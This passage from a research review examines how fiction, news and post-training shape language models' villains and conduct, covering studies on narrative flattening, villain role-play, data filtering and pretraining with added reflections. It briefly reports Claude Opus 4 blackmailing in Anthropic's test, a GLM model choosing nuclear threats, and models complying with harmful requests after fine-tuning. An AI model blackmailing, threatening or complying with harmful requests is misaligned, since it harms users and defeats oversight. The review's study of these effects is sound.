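The models did not copy this habit from their corpus. The name Elias was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in published novels, and it was also rare in the web pages used to train Olmo 3. Only about 4% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 words most typical of the models' stories, such as "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models towards the safest stories because many of the others contain adult content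 or copyrighted characters, but they did not test this. Their result still shows that an assistant's usual story can differ greatly from the fiction it learned from, so a mild story is not evidence that the corpus was mild.

### One model before and after post-training

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the choice of pretraining text may also contribute to weak storytelling. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can separate the two causes, because both have the same pretraining. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Narrative Flattening*, using the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They cut off 3,353 human-written short stories at four points and had the model write endings, first as a base model and then after each of three stages of post-training. A classifier labelled every sentence with its main emotion. The table gives the percentage of sentences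 expressing "conflict", which Li and colleagues define as anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust.

| Who wrote the ending | *New Yorker* stories | Stories from writing workshops | Stories from a public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original author | 20.0 | 11.2 | 9.9 |
| Base model | 46.6 | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| Model after learning from sample answers | 10.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Model after preference training | 8.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
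| Finished assistant | 7.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

For two of the three collections, the base model wrote about as much conflict as people did, which suggests that a base model continuing a story neither exaggerates nor softens human anger very much. These two are probably a better guide than the *New Yorker* collection, where the 46.6% figure looks like strong support for the worry about fiction. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres may be overrepresented in web text, but the model's *New Yorker* endings were also odd. They averaged roughly 41 words to a sentence, compared with 16 for the original authors, and the researchers had used a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A long, rambling sentence has more chances to include something hostile.

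The finished assistant wrote about half as much conflict as the workshop and website writers, and less than half as much as the *New Yorker* writers. Part of the change could have come from the prompt, because the later versions were told to continue the story, while the base model received only the story. Li and colleagues checked this by giving the base model the same instruction. For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79% to 69%, still far above the finished assistant's 21%.

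Other companies' models changed in the same direction, but less. The finished versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma had 33% to 39% conflict and surprise in their *New Yorker* endings, not far below the human 41%.

Fear did not decline along with anger. Sentences expressing fear or nervousness made up 8.0% of the endings by *New Yorker* authors and 10.3% of those by the finished assistant. The assistant's characters still face danger and worry about it, but they are less often angry or disgusted. Like word counts, though, this measure would miss a character who lies pleasantly.

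### A scheming queen loses her temper

Many good villains do lie pleasantly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether assistants could play them. They chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels:

1. moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*
2. flawed but good characters
3. egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily being malicious
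4. villains, such as the cruel young king Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*

Each model received a description of the character and the scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then looked for moments that didn't fit the character and deducted between 1 and 5 points for each. The score was:

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

Here *D* is the total deducted, *M* is the largest single deduction and *T* is the number of times the character speaks.

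In one scene, the manipulative queen Maeve wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. In the original story, she tries to seduce him by taking the shapes of other women. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool" and had Erawan threaten to send her back "in pieces". The Chinese model GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits instead, with smiles and subtle provocations. The judge deducted 4 points from GLM's Maeve for one lapse and 8 from Claude's for two, 5 for one and 3 for the other. If each Maeve spoke ten times (an invented number), GLM's would score 4.1 and Claude's 2.0.

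The test covered 18 systems, counting some models twice because they ran both with and without written reasoning. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models seem to have trouble with selfish characters and only slightly more trouble with malicious ones. Written reasoning before the answer did not help.

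Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the weak villains. Among villains, the traits with the largest average deductions were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52), all of which conflict with what developers teach an assistant. But the models also lost 3.43 points on loyal paragons, slightly more than the 3.39 they lost on manipulative villains. Nobody trains an assistant to be disloyal, so some traits may be hard to show in a short scene. The test also included no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the weakness.

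In the researchers' full collection of 54,591 character portrayals, Google's Gemini classed only 2.6% as villains and another 27.5% as egoists. The collection isn't a random sample of published fiction, but these figures suggest that the fiction models learn from contains far more selfish characters than wicked ones.

### What preference training does to villains

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about post-training by comparing a version of Olmo from before preference training with one from after it. The score for faithfulness to immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while the score for moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. Before preference training, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that preference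 training made a model harder to steer towards evil.

The same training improved the storylines, even in scenes with mostly immoral characters. A reader who preferred the newer version's stories might therefore not notice that its villains matched their descriptions less closely.

### Replaced or suppressed?

These results could mean that post-training replaced the adversarial scripts from pretraining with gentler ones, or that it only made the model less likely to use them. The difference matters for safety because an unusual prompt could bring back a suppressed script.

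Jun and colleagues found a way to recover much of the villainy without any retraining. Their method runs the model twice for each token, once with the full description of the character and once with most of the immoral details removed. It then exaggerates the difference:

new score = full score + (full score − cleaned score)

Suppose a threatening word scores 3 with the full description and 1 with the cleaned one. Its new score is 5, so the model becomes more likely to choose it. This method raised a small Qwen model's faithfulness to immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4, and Mistral Small's from 15.8 to 24.4.

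This supports the suppression explanation, because a model can't learn how a cruel man talks from a method that involves no training. But the description supplies some of the cruelty, and a model could score better just by following the description more closely. So the result is better evidence that the model can still express cruelty than that it has kept whole scripts for betrayal.

Experiments with prompts and training also suggest that post-training suppresses a model's range rather than erasing it. Tian and colleagues made GPT-4's stories about 40% more suspenseful by having it take turning points into account. *The AI Fiction Paradox* describes early results in which the same model wrote markedly different novels depending on the prompts and working method. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, taught finished models to switch into passages that resemble a base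 model's writing, and people judged the resulting stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons. That comparison measured creativity, not conflict, but it shows that post-training need not permanently narrow what a model writes. Claude Opus 4's blackmail is also consistent with suppression, if it did come from pretraining.

The best evidence for replacement is that asking for a villain often isn't enough to get one. Yi and colleagues told the models exactly which bad traits to portray, and still got shouting matches. When Jun and colleagues instructed the small Qwen model to stay in character, its average score in scenes with mostly immoral characters rose only from 18.9 to 19.7, while their own method scored 22.6. But these failures don't rule out suppression, because a simple request would also fail to bring out a strongly suppressed script.

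Suppression therefore seems more likely to explain most of the effect, though some of the weakness may have nothing to do with post-training. Jun and colleagues point out that manipulation and conflict may be harder to write than kindness. Researchers could test for suppression by training two models on a few dozen well-written villains, one pretrained normally and one pretrained on a corpus without villains. If the normal model improved much faster, it must have kept something from pretraining.

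### The cost to writers

This mildness is a practical problem for novelists and game designers. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that AI stories score roughly 20% higher than human ones for explicit moralising, and that the main character brings about the resolution in 69% of them, compared with 27% of human stories. *Breaking the Assistant Mold* (2026) reports that AI-generated characters overwhelmingly agree with moral statements and always answer questions directly. Such characters would be hard to use as suspects in a murder mystery, where the plot depends on people hiding what they know.

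In Li and colleagues' experiment, the gap was largest for literary fiction. The share of sentences with conflict or surprise was about 20 percentage points lower in the assistant's *New Yorker* endings than in the original endings, but only 6 or 7 points lower for the other two collections. The assistant wrote in much the same way whichever kind of story it was continuing.

An assistant can write better villains without becoming much more dangerous to use. When Jun and colleagues strengthened the immoral characters, a safety classifier flagged less than 0.7% of those characters' lines as unsafe, up from about 0.2% or 0.3%. But they checked lines one at a time, so they could have missed a villain who gradually persuades a user of something over a long conversation.

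### Does a poor villain make a safe assistant?

Playing a villain badly is weak evidence of good conduct. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th out of 18 at playing villains, yet its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, was among the models most prone to blackmail in Anthropic's test. They are different models, but a small update is unlikely to have removed both the inclination to blackmail and the ability to play a villain. Blackmail by email also takes some of the calculation that Claude's version of Maeve lacked.

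Two results hint at a connection in the other direction. GLM-4.6 played villains best, and a GLM model also chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons most often in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. That could easily be a coincidence. Researchers could check by giving the same 18 systems a range of conduct tests and seeing whether the ones that play villains better also behave worse.

Even a strong connection might not hold in unfamiliar situations. Olmo 3 had plenty of practice at writing fiction as an assistant, because its post-training data contained almost 79,000 stories. By contrast, the safety training for the Claude 4 models hardly covered acting independently. Mild fiction may therefore mainly show that post-training works well where developers have supplied many examples.

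## What happens when the mix of fiction and news is changed?

Developers can make an assistant's villains milder in post-training, but they could also change how much fiction and news the model learns from earlier in training. Researchers can test the effect by training several models on different mixtures and comparing them. Two teams have done this with whole genres. Both mainly measured ability, such as how well a model answers questions, and neither tested whether a model would deceive or threaten anyone.

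### Norwegian novels and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked the government for compensation if developers trained models on their material. The government wanted to know how much the material helped a model, so de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues measured this in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024).

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 40 billion words, mostly from web pages. They then made nine copies and trained each for another 10,000 steps on a different selection of copyrighted books and newspapers. They tested every copy on 28 tasks covering nine skills, including summarising, translation and world knowledge. The table gives the change in the total score, along with the score for fairness and truthfulness, the skill closest to conduct.

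| Text added | Billions of words | Change in total score | Fairness and truthfulness (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 53.5 |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% | 48.0 |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% | 56.5 |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% | 48.0 |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% | 53.9 |
| All books | 18.1 | +3.2% | 55.2 |
| All books and newspapers | 26.1 | +5.2% | 53.1 |
| Books originally in Norwegian | 13.4 | +3.4% | 55.4 |
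| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.5% | 54.4 |
| Translated books | 4.7 | −1.1% | 48.2 |

Fiction lowered the scores for reading comprehension, summarising and translation by about four points each, but the model trained on it wrote the most varied text. The gain from newspapers came entirely from two skills, translation and the handling of Norwegian grammar and idiom. The combined total of the other seven scores fell slightly.

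The score for fairness and truthfulness fell by more than five points after training on fiction alone or newspapers alone, but it rose after training on all books, which included the same novels. The drops may give some support to the worry about these two genres, but the tests covered only bias against groups of people and belief in common misconceptions. A model could do worse on misconceptions because characters in novels believe false things, without becoming more inclined to lie.

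The comparison was also somewhat unfair to fiction. Every copy trained for the same number of steps, which by a rough calculation meant about four passes through the novels but no more than one through the largest selection. This repetition may have lowered the fiction model's score. De la Rosa and colleagues didn't turn any of the nine copies into assistants, so their results don't show whether the differences would have lasted through post-training.

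### Removing books

In an older study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues removed text instead of adding it. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile, leaving out one of nine kinds of source each time. They then trained each model further to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

Leaving out books, about 7% of the text, lowered the average score by 2.7%. The only removal that lowered it more was that of the Common Crawl web pages, which made up 27% of the text. The Pile's books include nonfiction, and nonfiction helped the Norwegian model, so the two results are consistent.

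Longpre and colleagues also measured how often the models wrote "toxic" text (profane, sexually explicit, insulting or threatening). Leaving out books reduced the rate by 6.2%, more than leaving out any other source. This figure seems to be the average relative change across three tests. Most of it comes from one test, on which the rate fell from 4.6 to 4.0, with margins of error of 0.7 and 0.8. On the other two, the rate fell by less than two percentage points.

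Even a solid reduction in toxic text would be weak evidence about the effect of villains. The Pile's books stood out for their profanity and sexual content, so a model trained without them might simply swear less.

### A gap in the evidence

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that varies the amount of conflict or villainy in ordinary fiction or news and then measures how the resulting assistant behaves. Johnson and colleagues, who rated conflict in the Dolma corpus, say they do not establish a causal link between the stories in a corpus and a model's behaviour. They recommend experiments with controlled mixtures, though mainly to learn what makes a model good at storytelling.

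Some experiments come close to testing this. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave finished assistants long stories about bullying, betrayal and unfairness before asking them moral questions. The assistants' accuracy fell by 12% to 31% on average, and first-person stories had a stronger effect than third-person ones. But the stories were in the prompt and not in the training text, so the result doesn't show what a model keeps from pretraining.

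*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a small model to argue about moral dilemmas taken either from classic literature or from artificial examples. Most of the change in how the model argued came from the reward system, and the literary source reliably affected only how direct its answers were. Both sets consisted of dilemmas, so the study compared two sources of conflict and did not test the effect of changing the amount of conflict.

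Experiments that vary text about AI itself have found effects on assistants, including the one by Tice and colleagues.

### Removing violent stories, or using fewer of them

A developer worried about violent stories could remove them from the training data. A model trained on fewer stories of betrayal should predict betrayal less often, and may have fewer treacherous characters to draw on. Tice and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed most text about AI, which reduced the model's share of unacceptable choices before post-training from 45% to 31%. But the removed text and the test questions were both about AIs, so removing stories about human murderers may have less effect.

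Removing harmful text can also make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for harmfulness and pretrained models on different selections. They then gave all the models the same safety training, after which the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Because even harmless training can undo safety training, they next trained the models on some maths problems. After that, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained on only the safest pages complied with 43.8%.

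Maini and colleagues think the second model did worse because it was never trained on harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. This is plausible, but keeping only the safest pages also removes a lot of ordinary writing, which could have contributed to the result. The test also measured obedience to harmful requests, which is different from an assistant betraying its user without being asked to.

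The main drawback of removing text is that models lose ability. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 5% of a collection of web pages, scores on question answering fell by 0.7%, and when they removed 39%, the scores fell by 2.7%. Removing novels could also leave plenty of conflict in the collection, because Johnson and colleagues found that Reddit posts score high for conflict, as do the books on Project Gutenberg.

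Using fewer violent stories would harm the model's learning less than removing them all, since it could still learn from the ones that remain, but it would probably also be less effective. In the invented example of Helen's business partner, halving the share of fiction made only a small difference once the opening sounded like a novel. Nobody has tested this remedy on conflict in fiction or news.

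### Adding commentary

Another remedy keeps the harmful material but makes clear that it is harmful. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately harmful web pages with explanations. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child. A model trained this way learns about lynchings together with the reasons they were wrong.

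Adding the rewritten pages reduced compliance with harmful requests to 33.6%. Then adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses such requests reduced it to 25.1%, and finally adding educational articles about why the requests were harmful reduced it to 20.0%. Because the team added the articles last, the figures don't show how well they would have worked alone.

This rewriting method suits web pages better than novels. The team wanted every sentence to be safe when read by itself. Iago's "My lord, you know I love you" meets that standard even though it is a lie, so a rewritten *Othello* might keep his lies but remove the scenes that expose them.

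In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) left the original documents intact. They had a language model write short first-person reflections on each document, based on a written list of values, and inserted them at random points in the text. They did this for all the documents rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text, which together made up about 10% of documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made the corpus about half a percent longer.

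The team trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and gave them all the same post-training. When the reflections appeared throughout pretraining, the models chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Neither removing the harmful documents instead nor adding the reflections only at the end produced this improvement. The test compared the probabilities a model assigned to two options, so it measured the models' preferences more than their conduct.

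Each reflection was based only on the text before it, which would be awkward in a detective story. A reflection halfway through *Murder at the Vicarage* could condemn the murder but not the murderer, who has not yet been revealed. The reflections would be clearest about obvious villains and weakest about characters who seem trustworthy.

The method also depends on later training. Minder and colleagues found that its benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character in the reflections. Loss of ability seems to be a smaller problem. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports no obvious loss when measures like those of Maini and colleagues start earlier in pretraining.

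### Adding stories of cooperation

Developers could also keep the villains in the training text and add more good characters. In the persona selection model, this would raise the starting odds of a character who is honest even when nobody is checking, compared with one who only pretends to be honest.

The evidence comes from text about AI. When Tice and colleagues devoted about 1% of the pretraining text to documents about well-behaved AI systems, the model's unacceptable choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no matching documents. The improvement largely remained after post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents made unacceptable choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail.

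Each of these documents contained a conflict. An AI was in a situation where misbehaving would have been useful, and the document explained why it chose not to. If that is why the documents worked, stories without conflict might achieve very little. A human equivalent of these documents might be a story in which David wants the vice-president's job and still writes Linda an honest reference.

The loss of ability was small, at most four percentage points on average across seven standard tests. A less obvious drawback is monotony, because developers would probably have language models write the stories, and current assistants write many about lighthouses. Human editors could choose more varied ones, but that would be slow if the stories had to fill 1% of a corpus.

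### The case for keeping bad examples

A model needs to know about fraud to warn a user about a fraudulent email. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, leaving out books made models 1.3% worse at recognising toxic text, and the models that recognised it best were trained on a corpus with the least toxic pages removed.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make a stronger argument, that bad examples can make bad behaviour easier to remove. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than it has room for, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or "entanglement", of a concept *i* as

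*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| for any other concept *j*

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that insults have the direction (1, 0) and sport has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Their entanglement is 0.8, so moving the model's activity one unit away from insults also moves it 0.8 units away from sport. A developer who suppressed insults this way would also make the model worse at writing about football. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, Li and colleagues found that a concept became less entangled as its share of the training text grew.

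They then trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The table compares the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained on a corpus that was 10% 4chan text. The figures are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the two tests they used.

| What the researchers did after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
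|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model ruder but the treated models more polite. With steering, the benefit was greatest at 10% 4chan text and shrank when the team added more. Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest score in the table, but it also damaged that model's general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's.

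Tice and colleagues found something similar with text about AI. Documents about misbehaving AIs made the model slightly worse before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer unacceptable choices than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues. But some ways of adding such documents left the finished assistant worse.

This is a good reason not to remove every villain, but a weak reason to keep as many as a corpus has now. The benefit came from adding examples of something rare in the clean text, and villainy is not rare. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working "evil" vector almost as soon as their model wrote coherently. Insults are also easier to detect than betrayal, so a developer may not be able to suppress betrayal in the same way.

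### Designing the missing experiment

An experiment on fiction and news would need corpora that differ in conflict and in as little else as possible. Most of the text, such as manuals, code and encyclopaedia articles, would be identical. The stories and news reports would come in three versions:

- **Hostile:** people deceive, threaten or harm one another. Helen's business partner has stolen the firm's money, and the news report is about a fraud trial.
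- **Dangerous but not hostile:** a flood has ruined the firm's stock, and the news report is about a factory fire.
- **Quiet:** the partners plan a summer sale, and the news report is about a new bridge.

The version with floods and fires matters because peaceful text tends to describe fewer events. If the peaceful version produced a better-behaved assistant, the cause could be the lack of hostility or the lack of excitement. A difference between the hostile version and the one with floods and fires would suggest that hostility was the cause.

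Researchers could match existing documents for length, quality, eventfulness and how much they reveal of characters' thoughts. Johnson and colleagues have published ratings that would help. Alternatively, a language model could write all three versions from one outline, which would match them more closely. But the villains would probably be weak, as they usually are when assistants write them, and the experiment might find no effect for that reason.

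The documents should also appear in the same order in every corpus. When Minder and colleagues tested the effect of removing harmful documents, they left those documents in place but set the training procedure to ignore errors in predicting them, so the rest of the text reached each model at the same point in training.

The share of fiction and news should vary too. At its natural share of a percent or two, fiction might have an effect too small to detect, while a corpus that was half thrillers would be unlike anything developers use. Testing three versions at two shares each, with two training runs per combination to show how much results vary by chance, would take 12 models. Tice and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 chip-hours per model, so 12 models would take about 240,000. The Norwegian project used 270,000, though on a different mix of chips.

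All 12 models would then get the same post-training, and the researchers would test them before and after it. Before post-training, they would count how often each model introduces trouble when continuing openings that give no hint of genre. Afterwards, they would give each assistant real tasks with an opportunity to cheat, such as polishing a reference for a rival of the user, each in a dramatic and a dull version. They should also check whether the assistant has become suspicious of honest users, since a model could learn from villains to expect treachery without committing any.

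Detecting small effects would require many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 5% to 7%, the researchers would need about 2,200 trials in each group, even if training the same model twice gave identical results.

Finding no effect in a small model would not rule out an effect in a larger one. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, adding reflections throughout pretraining gave better results on the moral dilemmas than adding them only at the end. The advantage was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.
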